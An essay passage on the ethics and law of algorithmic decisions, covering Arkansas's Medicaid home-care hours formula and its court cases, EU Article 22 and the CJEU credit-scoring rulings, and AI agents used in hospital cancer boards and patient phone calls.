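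In 2016 the agency began to use the answers to set the hours as well. A Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes the procedure:

1. A nurse visits once a year and works through 286 questions, on everything from mental health to how much help the person needs with eating.
2. Software scores the answers and sorts people into levels of need, which the agency called Resource Utilization Groups.
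3. Each level has a standard number of hours, and that is what the person gets.

The nurse still had some influence through how she recorded the answers. But she could no longer add hours when she thought the standard number was too low, perhaps because a daughter who used to help had moved away.

Arkansas had reasonable grounds for the change. The University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* notes that assessors once had wide leeway, so two people with the same needs could get different hours from different nurses. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid also approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool.

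### The cuts

About 4,000 of the 8,000 people faced cuts, according to Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, the lawyer who fought the cuts (Common Dreams, 2025). The people who sued alleged an average loss of 43%, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A 43% cut takes someone from 56 hours a week to about 32, which is consistent with De Liban's statement to WMUK (2025) that some people went from eight hours a day to four or five.

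De Liban's clients had conditions such as quadriplegia and advanced multiple sclerosis, which do not get better. Recovery therefore could not explain such large cuts to their hours, though the nurses may have been too generous before. According to the summary of the 2017 ruling, after the cuts people went without food, stayed in soiled clothing, missed treatments, ran a greater risk of falling and became isolated, and their illnesses got worse.

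### What the courts ruled

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, sued in federal court. In November 2016 the judge ruled that the agency had not given adequate notice of the change in how it determined hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). A hearing officer overturned the cut to Ledgerwood's hours for the same reason, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

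Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court, accusing the agency of hiding the algorithm from the public. Arkansas law generally requires an agency to announce a new rule and invite comments before adopting it. Judge Wendell Griffen found that the agency's announcement had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the new method. In February 2017 he protected the seven from cuts while the case went on. On 14 May 2018 he barred the agency from using the method on anyone "unless or until" it had adopted the rule properly.

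Within days the legislature approved the agency's emergency rule, which used the same method. Griffen called the emergency "manufactured" and held the agency in contempt. The official who had signed the justification testified that she knew of no facts showing the imminent danger it described. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), because Griffen had only required the agency to adopt its rule properly and the law allows emergency rules. Two judges dissented.

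By then the agency had adopted another rule, in force from 1 October 2018, and Griffen had lifted his ban, as the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) records. De Liban writes that the legislature told the state to get rid of the system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by TechTonic Justice, the group he later founded, says the system was in effect through 2018.

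### Liao's summary and the errors

Liao writes that a judge found the state had improperly implemented the algorithm and ordered the state to stop using it. The judge did issue that order, but the reason was the state's defective announcement. The ban ended once the state had properly adopted a rule. None of these rulings rested on a finding that the formula was inaccurate. Liao also says that several people ended up in hospital. The 2017 summary does not list hospital stays among the harms, though the harms it does list make them easy to believe.

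His more important mistake is to attribute the cuts to software that miscoded cerebral palsy and ignored diabetes. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor implementing the tool made these errors inadvertently, that they came to light during the litigation, and that they lowered the hours of hundreds of people. But about 4,000 people faced cuts. Even if the errors affected 999 people, all of them among the 4,000, about three-quarters of the cuts had another cause.

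The other causes lie in the design of the system and in the hours the state attached to each level. Suppose two neighbouring levels provide 30 and 40 hours a week, and the higher one requires 12 points. Someone with 11 points gets ten hours a week less than someone with 12, or 520 hours a year, though their needs are almost the same. If she has 11 points only because the software ignored her diabetes, the vendor is at fault. If 11 is her correct score, she loses the hours even though the software worked as designed.

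| Why a person might lose hours | Where the fault lies | Would correct software have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software ignored diabetes or miscoded cerebral palsy | The vendor's implementation | Yes |
| She fell one point short of a higher level | A formula with few levels and fixed hours | No |
| Her level carried fewer hours than she needed | The hours the state adopted | No |

An audit of the software against its specification could have found only the first fault. To find the others, the agency would have had to compare the results with what people needed. It had been collecting ArPath answers since 2013, so it could probably have run the new method on old assessments before anyone lost hours, and asked the nurses about everyone whose hours fell sharply.

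### Who could have stopped it

The tool did not learn while in use and was far simpler than the deep learning systems that worry Liao. It was still an autonomous algorithm, because the hours it set took effect without a human deciding how much care each person needed. Liao writes that the department implemented the algorithm's "recommendation", but if this was advice, the department had decided beforehand to follow it in every case.

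Liao worries that nobody may be able to stop such an algorithm, but Arkansas officials could have stopped this one on any working day. It also worked slowly enough that hours cut in March could have been restored in April. The harm continued because officials chose to defend the system in court, while the people who wanted it stopped had to sue and the nurses who saw the patients had lost the power to help.

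Locking would not have helped either, because the software already gave the same hours for the same answers.

Recipients could avoid the algorithm only by giving up the care. The alternative for many was a nursing home, which could cost the state up to six times as much, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017). They had much less choice than a patient in Utah who decides not to use an acne app. A public service of this kind is the only provider most of its users can afford, so their continued use of it doesn't show whether they accept the algorithm.

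Recipients could appeal, and Ledgerwood's appeal succeeded. But he won because of how the agency had notified him of the cut, not because anyone had reassessed his needs and decided how much care he should have. That kind of review would have required the state to let someone override the formula. The state could answer that in 2018 a federal official told it not to use nurses' discretion to allocate hours, because the federal government would not approve a "subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. It is less clear whether federal officials would have rejected a narrower arrangement in which the formula sets the hours and a second clinician can approve written exceptions, which would have kept most of the formula's consistency.

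An official with the power to stop an algorithm can protect other people only if the official also has the knowledge and the motive to use that power on their behalf. In Arkansas, no official seems to have had the power, the knowledge and the motive together.

Liao's wider theory easily explains why the cuts were wrong. A person who goes without food and lies in soiled clothing lacks basic health and much of her control over her life, and state budget savings do not override her right to them. The theory would be less help if a smaller allowance had kept someone like Dobbs clean, fed and safe but left her no time for yard sales, because Liao does not say how much of a social life is enough.

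### A system people could reasonably endorse

In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham start from respect for persons instead of from what people need. They examine software that scores teachers, helps judges sentence defendants and checks tenants' backgrounds. They hold that such a system is justifiable to the extent that the people subject to it can reasonably endorse it. Whether those people can depends on how reliable the system is, whether it holds people to account for things they are responsible for, how high the stakes are, and how the burdens fall on some people relative to others.

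An assessment can be justified without the agreement of the people it applies to. A teacher may hate being assessed and still have no reasonable complaint about a fair assessment. Likewise, a home-care recipient in Arkansas did not endorse the formula that set their hours just by continuing to use the service.

The Arkansas system does badly on reliability because it ignored diabetes, and the stakes were very high. Its errors also put a special burden on people with particular illnesses. The responsibility condition fits this case less well. It rightly counts against sacking a teacher for her pupils' poverty, but a programme for disabled people should take account of things they are not responsible for, such as having cerebral palsy. At most, one can object that recipients suffered for the vendor's mistake.

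*What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, a chapter by Rubel, Castro and Pham in the same book, argues that people are also owed information. One of its cases is that of Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her severely injured son to move into her flat. A screening company reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, without saying what it was, and the manager turned him away. He had never been convicted of a crime. The manager made the decision but knew no more about the reason than Arroyo did, so she had nothing to contest.

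Rubel and colleagues give two reasons why this matters. People need information to act effectively, for instance by challenging a mistake in time, and to understand their own situation. Both reasons apply in Arkansas. A woman who loses 24 hours of help a week without knowing why cannot point out that the software ignored her diabetes. She may also wonder whether she gave the nurse a wrong answer, or whether somebody thinks she has been exaggerating. European law gives people some rights to contest automated decisions, but Rubel and colleagues make a moral claim, and they allow that other considerations can outweigh it.

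### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues also describe a wrong they call agency laundering. An institution launders its agency when it acts through a technology and lets the technology obscure the institution's responsibility, so that people do not demand an account of the results. Voters can blame an official who orders a cut in care, but the same cut looks like a measurement rather than a political decision when it comes from a questionnaire.

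The Arkansas case offers some evidence of this. The state had to choose how many hours to assign to each level, and scoring people's needs could not settle that choice. Yet the public announcement did not explain that the method was changing, and the agency presented the tool as objective. Responsibility was also spread among several parties. The vendor wrote the software, the research group interRAI developed the tool, federal officials insisted on something like it, and nurses entered the answers.

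The charge is hard to prove, though. The agency defended the method in court under its own name, and its announcement may have been poor out of carelessness. One could also object that a tax table leaves the clerk no discretion either, and nobody thinks the treasury is hiding behind it. But legislators adopt tax rates in public, and anyone can look them up and work out what they owe.

That makes the basis for Griffen's ruling look less like a technicality. If the state had explained in 2015 that a formula would replace the nurses and roughly how many people would lose hours, recipients could have objected before the cuts and voters would have known whom to hold responsible. On Liao's account, public notice is at most a means of preventing harm, while on Rubel and colleagues' account, hiding the change was itself a wrong.

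### Where the accounts come apart

The two accounts agree about what happened in Arkansas, but they would object to a different case for different reasons. In this hypothetical case, the state announces the method openly, the vendor makes no mistakes, and the hours are still so low that people go hungry. There is no laundering, and the formula reliably does what the state said it would do. Rubel and colleagues can still object to the stakes and the burden, but Liao's theory gives the plainer reason that these people have a right to the care.

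If a secret formula gave recipients ample hours of care, nobody would go hungry, and Liao would have little to object to beyond the risk that the formula could go wrong later. Rubel and colleagues would say that the state owes recipients, who depend on it every day, some understanding of how it treats them. I think they are right, though keeping the formula secret is a much smaller wrong than leaving people without food.

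Finally, if officials had instead ordered the nurses to halve everyone's hours, Liao's case for distinct scrutiny would not apply, because no algorithm would be involved. Yet the people affected would be no better off and would have no more say. Most of what was wrong in Arkansas therefore did not depend on a machine making the decision. The algorithm did, however, let officials make the cuts across the whole programme without any nurse having to agree, and it introduced errors that were hard for outsiders to see.

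The system that followed supports this reading. TechTonic Justice describes it as less technically complex, though it still used algorithms, and says it found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care. For many, the cuts took effect before they could appeal. One of them, Ginger Elder, says she received no services from 25 March to 26 May 2019 (*Elder v. Gillespie et al*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021). The agency conceded that it had cut off people who had asked to keep their care during an appeal, but said this was a mistake. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit refused to dismiss the suit that she and others had brought against state officials (*Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie*, 2022).

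## Credit scores and the European law on automated decisions

The home-care recipients in Arkansas won their ban because the state had broken a rule about public notice. European law regulates automated decisions directly, in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). To apply it, courts have to distinguish deciding from advising, as Liao's argument does. In the hardest case so far, a credit agency and a lender could each say that the other had made the decision.

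### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when assessing a person's behaviour.

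A company could try to avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in their 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". An organisation may still leave a serious decision entirely to a machine in three situations:

- it needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights;
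- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same safeguards, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

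A formula like the one in Arkansas would probably fall under Article 22, because the nurse recorded the answers but could not change the hours. A European government could use one if a law authorised it, but anyone who lost hours could ask for a person to intervene. Article 22 therefore often guarantees human intervention only after an automated decision, and only to people who ask for it.

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains, although the word "right" suggests that people must invoke the article before it protects them. The court's reading protects people who don't know that a decision about them is automated, whereas a right to refuse AI in medical care helps only patients who know it is being used.

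### The agency and the lender

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as the others did. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong.

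SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse took no action against the company, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

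Liao's table would put SCHUFA's score next to the radiology assistant, since the lender receives it and can ignore it. The CJEU disagreed in December 2023. It worked through the conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
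3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The CJEU concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on when deciding whether to offer, keep or end a contract.

The CJEU asked whether SCHUFA's calculation was automated, not whether the lender's refusal was. Whether an employee at the lender reads every application therefore makes no difference to the second condition. The employee's review matters only to the third condition, as evidence of how far the score determines the outcome.

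The CJEU adopted this reading mainly to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to. The lender might have the duty, but it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. OQ could then get an explanation from neither, much like Carmen Arroyo, whose building manager turned her son away because of a report the manager could not explain. Any company could also avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from another.

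This reasoning is persuasive, but the ruling did not settle whether SCHUFA was acting lawfully. Once the score counts as a decision, producing it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court could see only one possible basis for an exception, a German provision on scoring. It doubted that the provision was adequate, because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether it was.

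### How much reliance is enough

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the doubtful point was whether a score is a decision, and the CJEU resolved it by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly" and no method for measuring it.

A high refusal rate is a poor measure of how much a credit score affects a bank's decisions. Suppose that two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Without seeing the scores, staff at the first bank would refuse 55 of the same applicants. Staff at the second would refuse 95, because they look closely at income and debts, and people with low scores usually have too little income and too much debt. Both banks refuse low scorers in "almost all cases", but the score changes at least 43 outcomes in every 100 at the first bank and perhaps as few as three at the second. The same problem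 arose with the pathologists who agreed with an algorithm's mistakes, since most of them had also been wrong without it.

The test also makes the agency's legal position depend on what its customers do. If one bank follows SCHUFA's scores and another treats them as a minor factor, the same calculation counts as a decision about the first bank's applicants but only as information about the second's. An agency could require lenders to report how they use its scores, but treating every score as a decision would be simpler and protect applicants better.

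Lenders and agencies have some reason to prefer a third course, in which banks approve a few more applicants with low scores and both groups argue that the banks no longer rely strongly on the scores. This would be risky, because nobody knows how much reliance counts as strong.

### The explanation an applicant can demand

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

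The ruling entitles CK to an explanation that lets her understand the automated decision and challenge it (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The agency has to explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her. It does not have to disclose the algorithm (cdbf.ch, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. SCHUFA's reply to OQ would no longer be enough. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation (Rijo).

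CK's case shows why people need more than their score. Hers was already good, so knowing it did not help her understand why the operator had refused her. The CJEU suggested that an agency might tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. If CK learned, for example, that the operator would have accepted her without an unpaid bill on her record, she could show that she had paid it or that it was somebody else's.

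The right to an explanation is clearest when the decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. An applicant whose bank gives the score moderate weight has a much weaker claim to one, even if she would have been accepted with a better score. Part of the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU in 2023 therefore remains.

### The rules in December 2026

Article 22 itself has not changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One aim was to settle when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. A bank can always have a person review a loan application, so on a strict reading automation is hardly ever necessary. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

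Interviewed by Vorniceanu (2026) in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objects that companies could then justify automation simply by having a business model that depends on it. This is a good objection, because companies choose their own business models. But applicants would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result, so the main effect would be to let companies involve a person later and for fewer applicants.

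Governments have resisted part of the plan. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise among the member states that seemed to keep the structure of Article 22. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), still describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but accepts the Commission's point about necessity. It adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which is expected in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

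The EU's AI Act instead requires that people be able to oversee systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* explains that the person responsible must be able to understand and question an output and, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse it, and that this duty can apply even when a human formally makes the final decision. The act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome, but never those that profile people, so credit scores are always covered.

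These duties were to apply from August 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that an amending regulation adopted in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety legislation.

The oversight rule may protect someone like OQ less than it seems to. The banks in the SCHUFA case could already disregard a low score, but they almost never did. A bank could train its staff, give them full power to override scores, and still follow the score in almost all cases. The rule guarantees that staff can override a score, so a regulator would also have to check whether they do.

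The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, under a law passed in 2025. Companies there may now automate significant decisions without meeting one of the three European exceptions, unless the decisions use sensitive data. They must still tell people about automated decisions and offer a way to contest them, including human review, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). In practice, the change matters most for people who never complain, because a company in the EU needs a specific justification before it automates their cases, while a company in the UK usually needs only to provide the safeguards.

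The fine that Mills & Reeve discuss shows that regulators enforce the European rule. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, almost 2% of its worldwide turnover in 2025, because its software had automatically suspended drivers over low customer ratings or suspected fraud. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. Uber has appealed. On the authority's findings, this is an easier case than SCHUFA's, since one company ran the software and no human assessed the drivers.

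### Whether people have a right to a human decision

There is also a more basic dispute about whether a human should decide at all. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a human decision has no general justification. He considered four possible grounds for it: that humans are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that the state should make reasoned decisions fitted to the individual, and that machine decisions harm third parties.

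His scepticism is understandable. Humans are often less accurate than a good algorithm, and the reasons loan officers give may not be their real ones. Loan officers also generalise. One who distrusts people who often move house is judging an applicant by what others like her have done, as SCHUFA does, but with less data and no record of the rule.

Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In the statistical sense, a credit score is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 in 100 people given a 90% chance of repaying do repay. A court can check this far more easily than it can check whether a loan officer thought carefully.

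Calibration is a property of groups, so it doesn't guarantee that any one person's score is right. If an agency confuses a woman with a namesake who went bankrupt, its scores may remain almost perfectly calibrated across a million people, but she still can't get a loan. She knows the bankruptcy isn't hers, and she needs a person she can tell.

That is an argument for letting people contest decisions, and it also answers much of the worry about accuracy. Suppose that an algorithm refuses 10,000 people, 300 of them wrongly, and that human reviewers spot 60% of wrong refusals. If the reviewers re-examine everyone, they correct 180 mistakes, but they introduce more mistakes than they correct if they wrongly reverse more than about 1.9% of the 9,700 correct refusals. If only 300 people appeal, and half of them have a good case, the reviewers correct 90 mistakes, and they would have to wrongly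 reverse more than 60% of the other 150 refusals to introduce more mistakes than they correct.

Review on request corrects fewer mistakes in total, but it is much harder to do badly, provided that wrongly rejected applicants are more likely to appeal than others. If applicants don't know why they were turned down and appeal more or less at random, only 3% of appeals will have merit, and the limit falls back to 1.9%. The right to contest a decision is therefore of little use without the explanation that the CJEU required in 2025.

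Huq's defenders can reply that the reviewer does not have to be human. An AI system can now read an applicant's letter, compare it with the records and detect that two people share a name, and it may do so more thoroughly than a bank employee. Anyone who argues for a human reviewer then needs a reason other than catching errors.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer such a ground in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, some judgments should come from people who could themselves be judged in the same way. Unlike a juror, a machine could not one day stand trial. The argument is strong for criminal trials, where a community condemns one of its members. It is much weaker for loans, because a bank that refuses one is not condemning the applicant, and most people would probably rather have a quick, accurate answer.

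Liao's theory suggests a similar division. Human beings as such do not need a human to assess their loan applications in order to pursue the basic activities. They do need some control over their lives, and they lose part of it if institutions can deny them a home or a job for reasons they cannot learn or dispute. The theory therefore supports rights to an explanation and to contest a decision more clearly than it supports a right to a human decision, and it supports them only for major decisions. A €10 phone contract is a marginal case, although people who cannot get a phone at all may lose much of their social life. Lawmakers may still have good reasons to protect people in smaller matters, as they do with paid holidays.

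### Whether the CJEU's test supports Liao's distinction

As Liao recommends, European law attaches special conditions to algorithms that decide and imposes much lighter requirements on those that only advise. But the CJEU classed SCHUFA's credit scoring as a decision, while Liao would class it as advice because the lenders could have rejected every score. The CJEU gave no weight to this unused power. It looked at how the lenders behaved and what happened to the applicant, who had no power to reject the score.

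The CJEU therefore keeps Liao's two categories but sorts algorithms into them by influence. Leivaditis and colleagues propose a similar test for medicine, "effective decision influence", but they want scrutiny to grow with influence, whereas Article 22 applies in full above a threshold and not at all below it. A lawyer can defend a threshold because companies need to know which duties they have, but influence comes in degrees, so a threshold fits it badly.

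A score's influence on a lender also doesn't fully explain the lender's decision. Suppose that SCHUFA gives an applicant a 93% chance of repaying. A bank that lends to anyone above 90% will accept her and a bank that requires 95% will refuse her, so the score alone cannot explain the refusal. The second bank also decided how much risk to accept, and it did so for every applicant at once, much as Arkansas did when it fixed the hours for each level of need.

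The ruling does not clear the bank, because the CJEU left open whether the refusal was also an automated decision. On Liao's argument, both companies should face scrutiny, but of different kinds. The agency should have to show that its estimates are accurate, and the bank should have to justify its cut-off and give the applicant access to someone with the power to make an exception.

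## AI agents that carry out hospital work

An AI agent carries out a whole task, whereas SCHUFA's software calculates a score for the lender to use. The agent plans several steps towards a goal, uses tools such as a records system or a telephone line, and acts with little supervision. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) borrows a similar definition from the companies that promote agents. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, distinguish agents from conventional generative AI. A chatbot that explains a test result stops once it has answered, but an agent could go on to book an appointment and phone the patient a week later.

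Liao's table asks whether an algorithm advises or decides. An agent can do both before it finishes a task.

### A cancer team's assistant

In Britain, specialists meet as a team, often called a tumour board, to plan each cancer patient's treatment. Teams often have less than two minutes per patient, and missing information delays 7% of cases, according to a Cancer Research UK review cited in the University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025). Oxford researchers built TrustedMDT to help. It has three agents:

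1. One summarises the patient's records, including scans, pathology and biomarker tests.
2. One works out the stage of the cancer by international standards.
3. One drafts a treatment plan that follows professional guidelines.

The agents work inside Microsoft Teams, which the specialists already use for their meetings. Microsoft also helps pay for computing and data labelling, according to *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University*.

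The specialists can add information during the meeting, ask the agents to justify a recommendation, and reject the plan. They are least likely to catch omissions from the summary. Suppose the summary leaves out an old heart problem, and the draft plan includes a drug that strains the heart. The plan will look right to anyone who has read only the summary. A doctor who knows the patient may notice the omission, but she has only two minutes to do so.

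Errors can also accumulate from one agent to the next. If each agent were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be right in about 86% of cases. Andrew Soltan, the oncologist who leads the project, says the system has to check its work against the patient's history, which should catch some of these errors.

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby write that Oxford University Hospitals is piloting TrustedMDT in tumour boards, but the approved study is more cautious than that suggests. Researchers first compare the agents' output with experts' decisions on anonymous cases, and clinicians then use the system in simulated meetings. The University of Oxford says the system will need further studies before it can be considered safe enough for clinical practice.

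### An agent that phones patients

Hippocratic AI's voice agents already phone patients to schedule screenings and tests and to follow up on their care. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby put the total at over 115 million patient interactions across more than 50 health systems, and Hippocratic AI now claims more than 200 million in *Built For Trust*.

When a situation needs a person, the agent hands the call to a human nurse while the patient is still on the line, but this safeguard depends on the agent recognising the situation. The company also has specialised models check the main model's work in real time, so other AI provides the first check on the agent. The patient can hang up or phone her doctor, but she may not know that anything is wrong.

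Hippocratic AI says that more than 7,500 licensed clinicians have graded over 725,000 test calls. That is far more testing than Utah required before it let an AI prescribe, but the agents also reach far more people. Even if the graders had found no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be about four in a million, or about 830 in 200 million interactions. If the test calls covered several versions of the software, they would be weaker evidence about the newest one.

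### Advice and decisions in the same call

An agent might phone a woman who went home three days ago after treatment for heart failure. She might mention that she has been waking up breathless, which can mean that fluid is building up in her lungs.

| What the agent does | Advice or decision | Who could reject or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds her how to take her tablets | Advice to the patient | The patient, who can ask her doctor |
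| Carries on without passing the call to a nurse | Decision | Nobody, unless the patient seeks help herself |
| Books a clinic appointment in two weeks | Decision | The patient or the clinic |
| Writes a note for her doctor | Advice to the doctor | The doctor, once she reads it |

The second step is the dangerous one, and it hardly looks like a decision because nothing happens. The legal scholar Omer Pelled of Bar-Ilan University similarly notes that when AI talks to patients, it reassures them and answers their questions, but sometimes it also decides whether they seek human help. Pelled and Tamar Tavory argue that existing rules on AI mostly assume patients can protect their own rights once they have notice and information. A frightened patient who has just been told her symptoms are normal is badly placed to do so.

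Without the agent, however, patients often get no call at all. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 discharged patients have a warning sign. Nurses have time to phone 200 patients, so they speak to about ten of the 50 and recognise the sign in nine. An agent phones all 1,000 and recognises it in 35 of the 50. The agent finds 26 more of these patients, even though it is less likely than a nurse to recognise a warning sign on a given call.

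The agent compares less well with the nurses if its reassurance stops people from seeking help. In the worst case, none of the 15 patients it misses goes to a doctor. The nurses would then do better only if more than 26 of the 40 patients they never phoned (65%) would have sought help on their own. That seems unlikely for a vague symptom but quite possible for severe breathlessness. A hospital could therefore use the agent for everyone and also have a nurse phone the patients at highest risk.

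### How many hospitals use agents

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby report that 43% of the health systems in one survey were piloting agents and only 3% had moved them into live clinical work. Microsoft and The Health Management Academy conducted the survey among senior executives of American health care providers. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* describes the 3% as having agents in "live workflows", which need not be clinical. A third of respondents had no plans to explore agents within one to two years. Microsoft sells this technology but has no obvious reason to understate how many hospitals use it.

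Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 52.7% of the 182 health care organisations surveyed having at least one live agent workflow. Adoption has probably grown since the Microsoft research, but this figure does not measure adoption by hospitals nationally, because Black Book picked its respondents instead of sampling them at random and included insurers. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby's investment figures also include insurers. They come from a Deloitte survey of 100 technology executives, half of them at health plans, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment* (2026).

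Most AI agents in use at health systems do administrative work, according to *Health systems scale AI agents* in Becker's Hospital Review. At Intermountain Health, a group of 33 hospitals, one agent sorted more than 150,000 requests for IT help in five months. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine in Chicago said that high-stakes clinical use was "still in the first inning". *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026, technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham and other health systems were still listing AI uses they would not deploy.

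Yet Liao and Blumenthal-Barby name Northwestern among the health systems that use Hippocratic AI's agents. Both accounts can be true if the hospital does not count a phone call to a patient as high-stakes work. That is reasonable when the agent only reminds someone of an appointment, but not when the patient says she wakes up breathless. The stakes can change during a call, so a hospital cannot settle them by assigning the agent to a particular department.

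### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby identify four problems that agents and other advanced AI systems raise for the people who govern them:

- The risk changes over time. Systems update, drift and develop new behaviour, so one that was low-risk at the start may not stay low-risk.
- The systems act more independently (Liao and Blumenthal-Barby call this autonomy). As the chain of actions grows longer and people oversee less of it, a system may begin to operate well beyond its original purpose.
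- Systems interact, and together they can create risks that none would create alone.
- The risk depends on the context, including who the users are, how independently the system acts, and whether anyone can reverse what it does.

The least familiar of these problems arises when agents interact. Suppose one agent phones a patient and notes that she feels well, another summarizes the note in her record, and a third uses the record to move her down a waiting list. Each agent has done its job, but nobody has decided that she can wait. A hospital could easily end up with such a chain, since it may buy its calling agent from one company and its records agents from another. Checking each product separately would not reveal the problem.

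In 2023, Liao would have exempted TrustedMDT from his additional concerns, as he did the radiology assistant, because it works outside the body and only advises. In 2026, he and Blumenthal-Barby cite TrustedMDT as an example of why hospitals need new forms of governance. They also cite evidence that clinicians defer to bad advice, which weakens the premise behind the exemption. They do not say they are withdrawing the exemption, but they seem to leave little of it in place, because they think identical systems may need quite different governance in different settings.

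Under staggered learning, developers would check each new version before anyone used it, but Liao and Blumenthal-Barby now want hospitals to keep checking the system while it is in use.

Locking the model inside an agent does not stop the agent's behavior from changing. The agent may remember earlier conversations, the hospital may connect it to a new tool, or another company's agent may start sending it information. Locking is still worthwhile because it removes one source of change, but evidence from before the launch goes out of date faster for an agent than for a single-purpose tool such as the eye test.

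The 2026 editorial does not mention human rights. This omission makes the editorial easier for hospitals to accept, but it leaves them without a standard for deciding when a risk is serious enough to stop a system. Liao's theory would supply only part of that standard, because it rules out trading undue risks to patients for savings but does not define when a risk is undue.

### Agents that did what nobody wanted

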